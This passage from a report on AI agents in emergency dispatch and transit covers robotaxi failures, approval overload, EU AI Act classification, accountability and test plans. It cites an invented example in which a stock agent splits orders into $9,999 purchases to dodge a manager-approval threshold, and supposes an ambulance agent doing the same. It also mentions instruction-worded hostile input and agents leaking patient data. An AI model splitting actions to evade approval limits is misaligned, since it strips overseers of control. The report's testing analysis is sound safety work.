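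Individual cars also cause trouble on ordinary days. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars had disrupted emergency response and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. GSMinfo reports that Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, drove into an area that police had closed because of a mass shooting. Officers there have learned to knock on the window of an empty car so that it contacts support. Wilkins reports that calls from San Francisco's traffic management centre to Waymo about stalled cars take about 20 minutes on average.

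Waymo argues that its cars are much safer overall than human drivers. It told the San Francisco hearing that, by its own figure, they have 88 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't include harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late.

California regulates robotaxis at state level, so San Francisco can't set its own rules for them. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and equip each driverless car with a two-way voice device, so that a firefighter standing beside it can talk to a remote employee. An analysis for the California Legislature describes both duties. Waymo already had a hotline in December 2025, so the speed of the answer matters more than the line itself. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds, whereas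 city staff had waited 50 minutes.

The new rules also let emergency officials order driverless vehicles to stay out of an area. This would help at a single fire or crash, but in a blackout covering a third of the city, officials would have to close a very large area to the cars, and those already inside would still need to get out.

Other measures were at different stages in 2026:

- California Senate Committee on Transportation (2026) analysed a bill, SB 1246, with requirements for remote assistants, local technicians, emergency procedures and manual override systems.
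- SFTWA, a taxi workers' group, supported SFCTA's call for detailed disaster plans and possible mandatory limits on robotaxis during high-risk events.
- In September, Commissioner Baker put forward CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision on robotaxi passenger services.
- Texas announced rules on licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis had blocked responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

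Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. The strongest action came from California's Department of Motor Vehicles in November, over a different problem. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the department ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" after the company's cars had difficulties in construction zones on Highway 101. The state can therefore restrict a fleet quickly, but such an order may still come too late in a blackout, which can do its damage in an afternoon.

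### The same calculation for a dispatcher

The utilisation formula also applies to a dispatch centre where agents act only after approval. The units are open incidents, and the requests are the agents' proposals. Suppose one dispatcher has 20 open incidents, rising to 60 in a storm. The agents make a new proposal for each incident every 10 minutes, and checking a proposal takes 15 seconds. All the inputs in this table are assumptions except Waymo's 3,000 cars and 70 assistants.

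| Situation | Units | Time between requests from each unit | Time per request | Staff | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis, ordinary day | 3,000 | 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 70 | 71% |
| Robotaxis, surge | 3,000 | 15 minutes | 30 seconds | 70 | 143% |
| Dispatcher, ordinary day | 20 | 10 minutes | 15 seconds | 1 | 50% |
| Dispatcher, storm | 60 | 10 minutes | 15 seconds | 1 | 150% |

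The storm estimate is probably too low, because facts change faster in an emergency and the agents would revise their plans more often. The dispatcher also has to talk to crews. If radio traffic takes 18 seconds of every minute, the dispatcher has 42 seconds left for six proposals, or seven seconds each.

A dispatcher can work at that speed by accepting proposals without checking them properly. Waymo's overload was visible because the cars stopped moving, but in a dispatch centre it might not show at all. The queue would stay short, the records would contain a human approval for every ambulance, and automation bias would make the hurried approvals feel reasonable. A supervisor who watched only the length of the queue would conclude that the dispatcher was coping. A surge test could measure how many bad proposals the dispatcher approved.

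Adding agents can make this worse. If separate agents for ambulances, hospitals and road closures each ask for approval, one incident produces three times as many requests. An orchestrator could combine them into one plan, but a longer plan takes more time to check. Grouping decisions that depend on the same fact, as Waymo now does with blackouts, would help more. If a bridge closes, for example, the dispatcher could confirm the closure once, and ordinary code could then remove the bridge from every route.

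The agency must also decide what happens to a proposal that nobody has answered. A robotaxi can try to pull over, but a dispatch centre has no equally safe default, because waiting for approval delays the ambulance. The system could send the nearest free ambulance after 20 seconds, at the risk of sending the wrong one or leaving a district without cover. Or it could pass the proposal to another dispatcher, who in a storm will probably be just as busy.

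## Who answers for a decision that several agents made

When a dispatcher accepts an agent's proposal, the dispatch software records the dispatcher's name. If the ambulance arrives too late, an investigator can find that name in minutes. The reasons for the proposal are harder to find, because they may be spread across the records of two agencies, the company that connected the agents and the company that made the language model.

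Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations on AI, whereas the European Union chose binding rules. The EU's AI Act goes furthest in dividing duties among these parties, but the provisions most important for dispatch do not apply yet.

### Emergency calls on the high-risk list

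The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One way a system can qualify is by having a use on the closed list in Annex III. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatch. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, a briefing from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), says emergency services will need to review some of their practices.

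The European Commission gives the details in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. Even the final guidelines will not be binding until the EU's Court of Justice affirms them, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), but the draft is the best available indication of how regulators will interpret the list.

Under the draft, an assistant that listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition is high-risk, even though it only supports the call-taker. The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest software fits this description almost exactly. Software that transcribes calls and picks out keywords, without classifying the calls, is not high-risk. Norfolk's program, which transcribes 911 calls and alerts staff to words such as "gunshot", does some of both. A European supplier of such a product would have a reason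 to call it transcription, to avoid the high-risk label.

Non-emergency lines are less clear. The Commission takes its idea of an emergency call from EU telecoms law, where the caller contacts an emergency centre to get emergency help. Someone who rings a non-emergency number about chest pain may not have made an emergency call in this sense. But a system that answers such a line has to separate urgent calls from the rest, which looks like evaluating emergency calls. None of the draft's examples settles this, which matters because missed emergencies are the main danger of these systems.

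### Exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, improves finished human work, or looks for unusual patterns in past decisions. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, judges for itself whether an exemption applies.

Sorting documents into fixed folders is a narrow task, but ranking them by usefulness is not. The Commission's example for emergency services is a display that shows the on-scene commander each casualty's location and body temperature. The display would lose the exemption if it also ranked the casualties by who needs help first.

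Requiring a person's approval does not change an agent's risk class. An agent that proposes sending an ambulance and waits for the dispatcher to approve is classed as high-risk, just like one that sends the ambulance itself.

Splitting the work among several agents does not help a provider avoid high-risk classification either. The European Commission would treat the agents as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision, and it mentions agentic AI explicitly. C2AI's transcription agent would probably not be high-risk on its own, but it would be high-risk as part of a team that reports injuries and drafts the response. This seems right, because a transcription error can pass unchanged into the plan.

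### Timetables, rosters and traffic lights

Annex III has no entry for public transport. The closest entry is point 2, which covers safety components in the management of road traffic. Software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic is high-risk under the draft if a member state has officially identified the road authority or other operator using it as critical. A platform that only analyses traffic flow is not high-risk.

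Software that builds bus timetables or assigns vehicles to trips mostly saves money, so it falls outside the list. An amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), supports this reading. Under the regulation, a system used solely for purposes such as service efficiency, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is.

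An agent that checks drivers' hours could meet that second test, because its mistakes can put a tired driver behind the wheel of a full bus. It would probably still fall outside point 2, since a bus operator is not normally a road authority, and the EU's directive on critical entities lists public transport separately from roads. But the draft is inconsistent, because one of its high-risk examples for road traffic is a translation tool for control centres and drivers, and the Commission justifies that example by citing the safety of public transport.

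Software that assigns drivers' shifts is high-risk under a different entry, on employment, if it considers how punctual drivers are or how often they decline shifts. That entry does not cover software that assigns shifts only by availability and licence.

### One system for ambulances and buses

Suppose a city buys a single system whose orchestrator dispatches ambulances and plans replacement buses. If the agents work together on dispatch, the whole system is high-risk, including the agents that mostly handle late buses. An agent is exempt only if it can be separated from the rest of the system and does not feed into the dispatch decision.

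A city could reduce its legal duties by buying two separate systems and letting them exchange messages. In the invented tunnel fire, the ambulance service's agent and the metro operator's agent exchanged messages this way, and both planned to use Canal Street. The draft doesn't make clear whether two agencies' agents would count as one system. The answer depends on how the components are configured and what they are meant to do together, and nobody had configured these two as a pair. If they count separately, only the dispatch agent is high-risk, and the law covers only its side of the exchange in which the error arose.

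### What the high-risk duties require, and from when

The provider must assess and reduce the system's risks, document it, declare that it conforms to the rules and register it. The agency that uses the system, the "deployer", has lighter duties. But an agency can become a provider without meaning to. According to the Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), this happens when an organisation uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or builds its own agent for one. A dispatch centre would take on all of a provider's duties if its staff connected a chatbot to the call queue and asked it to rank waiting callers.

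Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for checking a proposal or requires the deployer to measure how many bad proposals its staff catch. A dispatcher with seven seconds per proposal could therefore have the right training and a working override button without providing much oversight. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, but the Act does not say so.

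Under Article 27, a public body must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before first using it. It has to identify who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. A dispatch centre might examine whether the system misses more emergencies among callers who speak the language poorly.

Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) point out in *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes* that road-traffic systems under point 2 are exempt from this assessment. They are also exempt from Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. A patient could probably demand an explanation for a delay caused by a bad dispatch decision, but not for one caused by an automated traffic light.

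These duties will apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. A dispatch centre that starts using agents in November 2027 could have more than two and a half years before it has to comply. Suppliers often replace the language model in a system, and it is unclear whether that would count as a significant change.

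One reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems has appeared.

Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that talk to the public so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Some crime-fighting systems are exempt, but not those that the public uses to report crimes. The duty applies whether or not a system is classed as high-risk, so it also covers AI on non-emergency lines.

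### American rules and Singapore's framework

Cities and counties run most American 911 centres, and no federal law seems to have been written specifically for the AI they use. A 2025 White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test and assess "high-impact" AI, but it does not bind a county dispatch centre. Federal transit safety rules do not mention AI, but they require larger agencies to assess service changes that could create new hazards, and an agent that turns buses around could well be such a change.

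A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires state and local government bodies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use. Neither law divides responsibility among the agency, the integrator and the model's maker. California's robotaxi rules are more demanding, but they apply to vehicles and the companies that run them.

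Where no specific rule applies, responsibility depends mainly on contracts and negligence law, and many states protect 911 centres from claims over ordinary negligence. This leaves much to local managers. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, the police chief Ramos advises his colleagues to introduce AI in phases and keep human judgement at the centre of critical decisions. He also expects that dispatchers could become supervisors of advanced systems, stepping in when a case is complex or risky. People often do this kind of checking badly.

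In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI that asks organisations to divide responsibilities among their staff and suppliers. Butt and colleagues call it the first national attempt at guidance for agents, but note that it covers deployment within an organisation. It does not cover several authorities whose systems affect each other. In the tunnel fire, it would help each agency organise itself but would not show who was responsible for the conflict between the agencies.

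### What an inquiry into the tunnel fire could show

If a patient were harmed because an ambulance got stuck behind a replacement bus, an inquiry could reach different findings about each party. It would need separate records to support each one.

| Party | Possible finding | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The two agencies | They let their agents settle plans with each other but had no way to compare streets | Permission settings, who approved them, risk assessments, warnings from staff |
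| The integrator | Its software let agents send a plan without naming the streets | Contract, specification, test results, later changes |
| The model's maker | The model often left out facts that its instructions told it to include | Exact input and instructions, model version and settings, known faults |
| The dispatcher or controller | They approved a plan despite seeing a conflict | What was on the screen, for how long, and what else was waiting |

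The finding against the agencies is probably the strongest. The ambulance service allowed its agent to answer "no objection" to another agency's plan without asking anyone, and somebody must have chosen that setting or left it at the default. The 1993 inquiry into the London Ambulance Service had records showing that a warning about testing never reached the service's board, and an inquiry into agents would need similar records.

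Whether the integrator is at fault depends on what the agencies ordered. If the specification required every plan to list its streets, the missing street is the integrator's fault. If nobody asked for this, the integrator can say that it delivered what the agencies wanted. If each agency had its own integrator, each integrator could claim that comparing the plans was the other's job.

The case against the model's maker would be the hardest to prove. The transit agent's message did not name Canal Street, but this is the model's error only if its instructions told it to name every street. Because a model's output varies, the investigator would have to run the same input many times. If the street were missing in 3 of 1,000 runs, a simple check in the integrator's software should have caught it. If it were missing in 400, the model was unsuitable for the job, and the investigator would then ask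 who knew that. This test is possible only if the maker can still run the old version, so an agency should require this in its contract.

The amended Act gives the investigator some help. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and tools about the information and technical access they will give. When a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also disclose known faults. This second duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed in this way. The original provider could put such a restriction in its standard terms, and an agency that changed the system anyway would have a provider's duties without the documents needed to fulfil them.

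Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they must define and assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These responsibilities concern "systemic" risks from the model as a whole, so they would be of little help in explaining why one message left out a street.

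Neither the dispatcher nor the controller could see both routes when they gave their approval, but a log with only their names, the times and the word "approved" would suggest that they had overlooked the conflict.

### The missing half of the log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the transit agent is not high-risk, these duties cover only the dispatch agent. Its log would contain the message that did not mention Canal Street, but not the information the transit agent had when it wrote the message. Asking the transit agent afterwards would not recover that information, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced its output.

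Six months is also short for a case that may reach court years later. Two agencies that let their agents exchange messages would do well to keep the messages from both sides for several years, label them with a shared incident number and synchronise their clocks. If one clock was three minutes slow, the records could wrongly show that the dispatcher approved the ambulance route after the bus plan arrived.

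The patient would have trouble even with complete logs. Butt and colleagues explain that EU data protection law lets people contest an automated decision only if it was made solely by machine, and that nominal supervision by control-room staff may be enough to remove that right. Here, people had approved both plans. In February 2025, the EU also withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose technical documents, but the patient would still have to connect the harm to a defect.

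Butt and colleagues propose their own 25-measure governance scheme, so they have some interest in finding a large gap. They may also understate what the revised directive offers, which lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. But the directive helps only when a product is defective, and both agents in the tunnel fire may have worked as designed.

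### Blame for the nearest person

M. C. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for the failure of an automated system tends to fall on the person closest to it, even if that person had little control. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, because the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the design of the systems.

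The London ambulance failure fits this pattern, because managers blamed the crews for a breakdown that had more to do with the system's design. In the tunnel fire, the controller who approved the buses would be the obvious person to blame. Operators do sometimes make serious mistakes and can be at fault, but Elish's argument is a good reason to record what they could see and do.

Ben Green objects to the oversight rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these rules require. The rules can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing out that a person approves every decision. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review before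 adoption.

Green wrote before the current language models, but asking a person to approve agents' decisions raises the same problem. The Copenhagen trial partly supports him, since dispatchers missed cardiac arrests that the software had flagged. But most of the alerts were false, so the dispatchers' scepticism was also somewhat useful. People can be poor at checking a machine and still prevent some of its errors, so an agency needs evidence about its own staff and system.

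Article 14 partly addresses this criticism by naming automation bias, but asking people to stay aware of the bias does not give them the time or information to overcome it.

### The case for a named decision-maker

There are still good reasons to make a named person responsible for each important decision. During an incident, crews need someone who can change the plan at once, without first working out which company's agent produced it. Afterwards, the patient's family needs someone who has to answer their questions. Someone who must defend the results also has a reason to complain about a bad tool before it hurts anyone. Without such a person, the agency can blame the integrator, the integrator can blame the model, and the model's maker can point to its terms of use.

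People should also make some decisions, such as whether to send a district's last free ambulance, because the public should be able to question them.

It makes sense to hold a dispatcher responsible for a single dispatch only if they had the relevant facts, enough time to consider them and the authority to refuse, and knew that their employer would not punish them for slowing things down. If a dispatcher has to accept a proposal every seven seconds, the manager who decided on the staffing and the number of approvals should answer for the result.

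A senior official should also take responsibility in writing for what the agents may do without asking. In the tunnel fire, this would have included the permission to reply "no objection", and that permission probably mattered more than either of the two approvals that evening. Agencies could borrow the four roles from the code for model makers. For example, the head of the control room might own the risk, while someone outside it checks whether the safeguards work. For agents that deal with other agencies, both sides would have to agree on one person with the authority to disconnect them.

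## What a test before deployment would have to cover

An official who takes responsibility for what AI agents may do without asking needs evidence that the agents can act safely. No established standard sets out what that evidence should be. The most detailed guidance is *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), which the Gradient Institute in Australia produced with government support. It explains how an organisation that controls all of its agents can analyse the risks of letting them work together.

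### The Gradient Institute's method

Reid and colleagues start with six ways in which a group of agents can fail:

- a mistake by one agent passes to the others and grows
- agents misread, ignore or forget each other's messages
- agents built on the same model fail on the same input
- agents repeat a wrong claim until it looks like a consensus
- an agent misjudges what another agent knows or will do
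- agents pursue separate targets that conflict

The experiments on puzzles and debates produced examples of most of these, but not of conflicting targets. In an invented example from the Gradient Institute, one agent keeps a shop's shelves full while another limits spending. When the spending agent requires a manager's approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. An ambulance agent that needs approval to move three vehicles at once might likewise move them one at a time.

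The organisation then tests the agents in four stages: simplified scenarios, a realistic but isolated copy of their working environment, a small pilot with extra supervision, and full service with monitoring. Mistakes do more harm at each successive stage, so it is better to find them early. The results of each stage are also a check on the one before. If agents lose one message in 100 in the isolated copy and one in 20 in the pilot, the copy lacks something important, and the organisation should find out what before it continues.

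Reid and colleagues focus most on whether a test measures the right thing. Counting messages that express agreement, for example, measures coordination poorly. In the invented tunnel fire, the dispatch agent's "no objection" would have raised that score, even though both agencies had planned to use Canal Street.

Simulations also tend to be easier than real service, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of 4, a simulated rate of 0.5 percent becomes an estimate of 2 percent. They give no formula for the factor and say only that it should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. An agency could roughly estimate it by comparing error rates on simulated calls with those on recordings of similar real calls.

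The method has large gaps for a dispatch centre. It doesn't cover how much harm a failure would do, whether the risk is acceptable, or how well people and agents work together. It also assumes that one organisation controls all the agents, which was not the case in the tunnel fire. Reid and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe their work as a starting point.

### Scores from a simulated wildfire

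*CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) already provides the kind of simulation that the first stage calls for. It simulates a forest fire in which each agent controls a firefighter, bulldozer, drone or helicopter and can observe only its own surroundings. The researchers tested four published multi-agent systems, all running on GPT-4o, and compared them with a team that did nothing.

| Mission | Maximum score | Best of the four systems | Doing nothing |
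|---|---|---|---|
| Cut marked trees, large map | 75 | 72 | 0 |
| Find a fire, small map | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Find a fire, large map | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue nine people from a known place | 9 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Find five people and rescue them | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Put out a fire at a known place | 0 | −593 | −520 |
| Contain a fire without water | 0 | −737 | −661 |
| Find a fire and fight it | 0 | −1,063 | −1,063 |
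| Full mission | 0 | −5,516 | −5,503 |

In the fire missions, a team loses one point for each tree destroyed and 20 for each agent lost. In the full mission, it also loses 100 for each civilian lost. The four systems were good at work that divides easily, such as cutting trees, but none rescued anyone it had to find first. Against a fire, none did better than doing nothing, and some did worse because they lost agents. When a fire broke through a boundary, most agents kept to their old plan. The scores varied widely across only 3 to 10 runs of each mission, so small differences mean little.

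GPT-4o is now old, but newer models alone did not solve the problem. *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) extended the simulation to 25 missions with up to 50 agents and ran it on eight models, including ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same four systems succeeded in only 7 to 14 percent of runs.

A new system, ORCH, had a success rate of 53 percent. It puts managing agents in charge of groups of other agents. Some managers divide up work that can happen at the same time, such as searching different areas, and others put phases in order, such as finding the fire before flying in a crew. A human expert designed this hierarchy for each mission. When a language model designed it and a second model criticised the design, the success rate fell to 42 percent. Without the second model, it was 35 percent.

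How a developer arranges the agents therefore seems to matter a great deal. Under ORCH, ChatGPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Gemma-4-it and Qwen-3.6, so a city can't judge a team of agents by the reputation of its model. The 53 percent figure warrants some caution because researchers from the same university laboratory built both the simulation and the winning system. Neither study tested human crews or a single agent in charge of everything, so it's hard to say whether 53 percent is good.

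Tests of multi-agent systems often lack a comparison with a single agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that researchers often score teams of agents on tests made for single agents, where extra computing alone can raise the score. It therefore recommends also measuring how much work the agents do in parallel and how useful their messages are.

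The disaster benchmark *GeoDisaster* (2026) tests whether a model can analyze maps and satellite images over several steps, and *DisasterBench* (2026) tests whether a model can link similar disaster-response tools into a plan that runs. Both could help an agency choose a model for one agent, but a good score on either wouldn't show that a team of agents can direct ambulances.

### What other guidance adds

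Standards bodies cover some of what the Gradient Institute leaves out. Reid and colleagues refer readers to ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on assessing how AI affects individuals, groups and society. An impact assessment helps an agency decide which failures matter most, but doesn't measure how often they happen. Reid and colleagues also cite Japan's AI Safety Institute on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Red teaming works well for finding faults, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how common they are.

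The US standards agency NIST has an initiative on AI agents that includes methods for assessing their performance, resilience and security, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also asked for comments on how to secure agents. Pillsbury says this work may later lead to guidance, so a city buying a system now can't require suppliers to pass a NIST test for agents.

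Guidance for 911 centres is more general. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an infographic from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises centres to evaluate how AI affects operability, interoperability, security and resilience. These are sensible categories, but each centre still has to decide what to measure and what result is good enough.

APCO International, the association of public-safety communications officials, has set up a working group to write an AI standard. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* lists training, cybersecurity, legal questions and implementation among the topics. It doesn't mention testing before deployment, though this could come under implementation. A separate draft standard, described in *APCO Seeks Comments on Candidate Standard for Non 9-1-1 Call Processing*, covers how 911 centres deal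 with outside call centres. Its rules for handovers between them might also suit an AI system that passes callers to a person.

Mass Transit's *APTA releases resources to help public transit agencies utilize AI, ML tools* describes a primer and four briefs, one of which guides agencies through buying, piloting and monitoring AI. The article's examples are mostly about how much a tool produces. In California, the Alameda-Contra Costa Transit District used cameras with image recognition to enforce its bus lanes, and citations rose from 22 to 787 over comparable two-month periods. A test would also have to count how many of the 787 citations were issued in error.

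### How many emergencies a test needs

Reid and colleagues recommend repeated runs but don't say how many. For rare errors such as missed emergencies, the number is very large. Suppose a system misses a share *p* of emergencies, independently of each other. The chance that it misses none in *n* emergencies is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any miss rate that would make a clean result less than 5 percent likely. The limit is the value of *p* for which

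(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *pn* must be about 3, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system misses none of 3,000 emergencies, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 in 1,000. If it misses one, the test needs about 4,700 emergencies to give the same bound.

Only emergencies count towards the 3,000 the test needs. If 1 call in 200 on a non-emergency line is an emergency, the test needs 600,000 calls. A line with 50,000 calls a year, like Norfolk's, would take 12 years to receive them. A six-month trial there would include about 125 emergencies. If the system caught all of them, its miss rate would probably be below 2.4 percent, which could still mean up to six missed emergencies a year.

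The test also has to find emergencies that the system missed. The centre should compare the calls the system treated as routine with ambulance, police and hospital records from the following day, much as the Copenhagen researchers used a cardiac arrest registry. Staff should also listen to a random sample of these calls, since not every missed emergency will appear in those records.

Recordings of past emergencies can speed up testing because the centre already knows how those emergencies ended. But a recorded caller can't answer a new question, so recordings mostly test transcription and the first assessment. Recorded 911 calls may also be too easy a test, since people who dial 911 usually know that they have an emergency.

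Simulated callers can answer questions, and they let a centre rehearse a rare situation hundreds of times. But 3,000 simulated calls without a miss would bound the miss rate only for simulated callers, and the calls are far from independent if they are all variations on the 50 patients in DispatchMAS. Actors or off-duty staff who know the symptoms but choose their own words would be slower but more realistic. Because a run of simulated calls without failures proves fairly little, such calls are most useful for finding faults, and even a single failure with an artificial caller is worth investigating.

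### Ten tests, from one agent to full service

The following plan is for a dispatch centre whose agents listen to calls, write reports and propose which ambulances to send. A bus operator could follow the same steps in the same order, with proposals for short turns and drivers' breaks in place of ambulances. When the plan compares the team of agents with a single agent, both should have the same information, tools and computing budget.

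| Test | Measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each agent alone | Share of addresses, injuries and priorities that are wrong | Call-takers and a single agent on the same recordings |
| 2. Handovers with planted errors | Share of the errors that reach the final plan | Staff and a single agent with the same faulty reports |
| 3. A replayed worst day | Share of urgent patients reached in time | What staff achieved that day, and a single agent |
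| 4. Dispatchers who check proposals | Share of planted bad proposals caught, and how fast | Dispatchers' own error rate without agents, and their catch rate with a single agent |
| 5. Loss of network or model | Minutes until staff dispatch by hand, and incidents lost | Present drills for software failures, and the same test with a single agent |
| 6. Hostile or misleading input | Share of attempts that change a decision or reveal private data | Call-takers and a single agent facing the same attempts |
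| 7. Language and neighbourhood | Miss rate and time to reach help in each group | Present service for the same group, and a single agent |
| 8. Shadow running | Share of disagreements in which experts prefer the agents' choice | Staff decisions on the same incidents, and a single agent |
| 9. Staged release | Missed emergencies and response times | Similar weeks under present practice, and a single agent's shadow results |
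| 10. Retest after an update | Cases that the old version passed and the new one fails | The old version, current staff results and an updated single agent |

### Planted errors and a replayed storm

To test an agent alone, the centre can play it recordings with confirmed addresses and outcomes. It should repeat each recording several times and add noise or change the wording to see whether the agent mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty". The agent must have the same instructions and tools it will have in service, since even a small change in the wording of its instructions can alter how it behaves. Reid and colleagues also recommend finding the tasks that have no backup. If only one agent handles addresses, it needs the most thorough test.

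For the handover test, testers plant one error in an agent's output, such as a wrong number of injured people, a missing street or an ambiguous word, and let the system run. In another of the Gradient Institute's invented examples, an agent that manages the electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements interprets this as "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. Testers should record whether each planted error reaches the plan and how much damage it does, since sending ten unnecessary ambulances is worse than sending one.

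Reid and colleagues also suggest having agents predict what other agents will do and comparing the predictions with what happens. For instance, the test could require the dispatch agent to list the streets the buses will use before it accepts a bus plan. If its list often leaves out streets like Canal Street, it shouldn't accept bus plans. This test only works if both agencies connect their agents to a shared test environment.

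A language model can search the logs of all these runs for misunderstandings, but people should first label a sample and check that the model's answers match their labels.

A test could replay one of the dispatch centre's worst days, such as a storm in which it nearly lost control. Testers would feed the recorded calls, radio messages and vehicle positions into the system at their original times, including the gaps and mistakes. Once the agents send a different ambulance from the one sent that day, the records are no longer a reliable guide, because nobody knows exactly how long the new ambulance would have taken. A simulator then has to estimate the journey, so testers should first run it with the dispatchers' original decisions to check that it reproduces the actual arrival times.

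They can then raise the number of calls by half. They can also remove some of the vehicle positions, because bad data was a main cause of London's failure in 1992. The utilisation formula from the robotaxi case gives an early estimate of when approvals will pile up. The centre should also keep a second bad day secret from the developers, in case they have tuned the system to the first.

### Dispatchers who check the proposals

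The fourth test matters most for any system that relies on human approval. Dispatchers work through simulated incidents, and testers replace some of the agents' proposals with bad ones. The bad proposals must be fairly rare, or dispatchers will be more alert than on a normal shift. At two proposals a minute and one planted error in 50, a dispatcher would see 20 errors in a little over eight hours.

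Ten dispatchers would see 200 planted errors. If they caught 140, the catch rate would be 70 percent, with a margin of at least 6 points either way. Suppose that 2 percent of the agents' real proposals are bad. Dispatchers would then approve bad proposals in

0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006

or 6 of every 1,000 cases. If the same dispatchers make only 4 comparable mistakes per 1,000 without agents, the system makes the service worse even though a person approves everything.

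Testers should also measure how many faulty proposals dispatchers catch under a storm workload, when they may have seven seconds to review each one. They must also count the good proposals that dispatchers reject, because a dispatcher who rejects every proposal would catch every error. Managers should promise not to use the results against individual staff, who might otherwise reject too many proposals to protect themselves.

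Speed matters as well as accuracy. Reid and colleagues propose measuring how long a person needs to trace a bad plan back to the original mistake. A dispatcher might reject an ambulance assignment in five seconds but take ten minutes to discover that the address came from a faulty transcript. In the meantime, the dispatcher may receive more bad proposals based on the same address.

### Lost connections, hostile input and unequal results

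The centre tests the return to manual work by cutting off the agents without warning during a busy simulated hour. It should test partial failures separately, because staff may wait a long time for a slow system before giving up on it. The centre should repeat the exercise every few months, since people lose skills they no longer use.

Testers can give the system hostile and misleading input, such as false reports, calls that contradict each other, and messages worded as instructions to the agents. They should also add a faulty agent to the team to see whether the others follow it. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping these testers independent of the developers, whose deadlines give them a reason not to find faults. Agents can also leak information when nobody attacks them. For example, a dispatch agent might include a patient's diagnosis in a message to the bus company.

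An average can hide poor results for a small group. If 2 percent of 3,000 emergency callers speak Vietnamese, the test includes only 60 of them. Even with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate for that group is about 5 percent, which is 50 times the bound for the whole city. The centre would have to collect extra calls from Vietnamese speakers or ask volunteers to play callers. It should compare the results with the service these callers get now, which may include a wait for an interpreter.

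The test also needs to check results by neighbourhood, partly because agents may move ambulances away from districts with fewer calls. If it compares 40 groups at a 5 percent significance level, about two will appear to differ from the average by chance, so an alarming result is a reason to collect more data before changing the system.

### Shadow running and staged release

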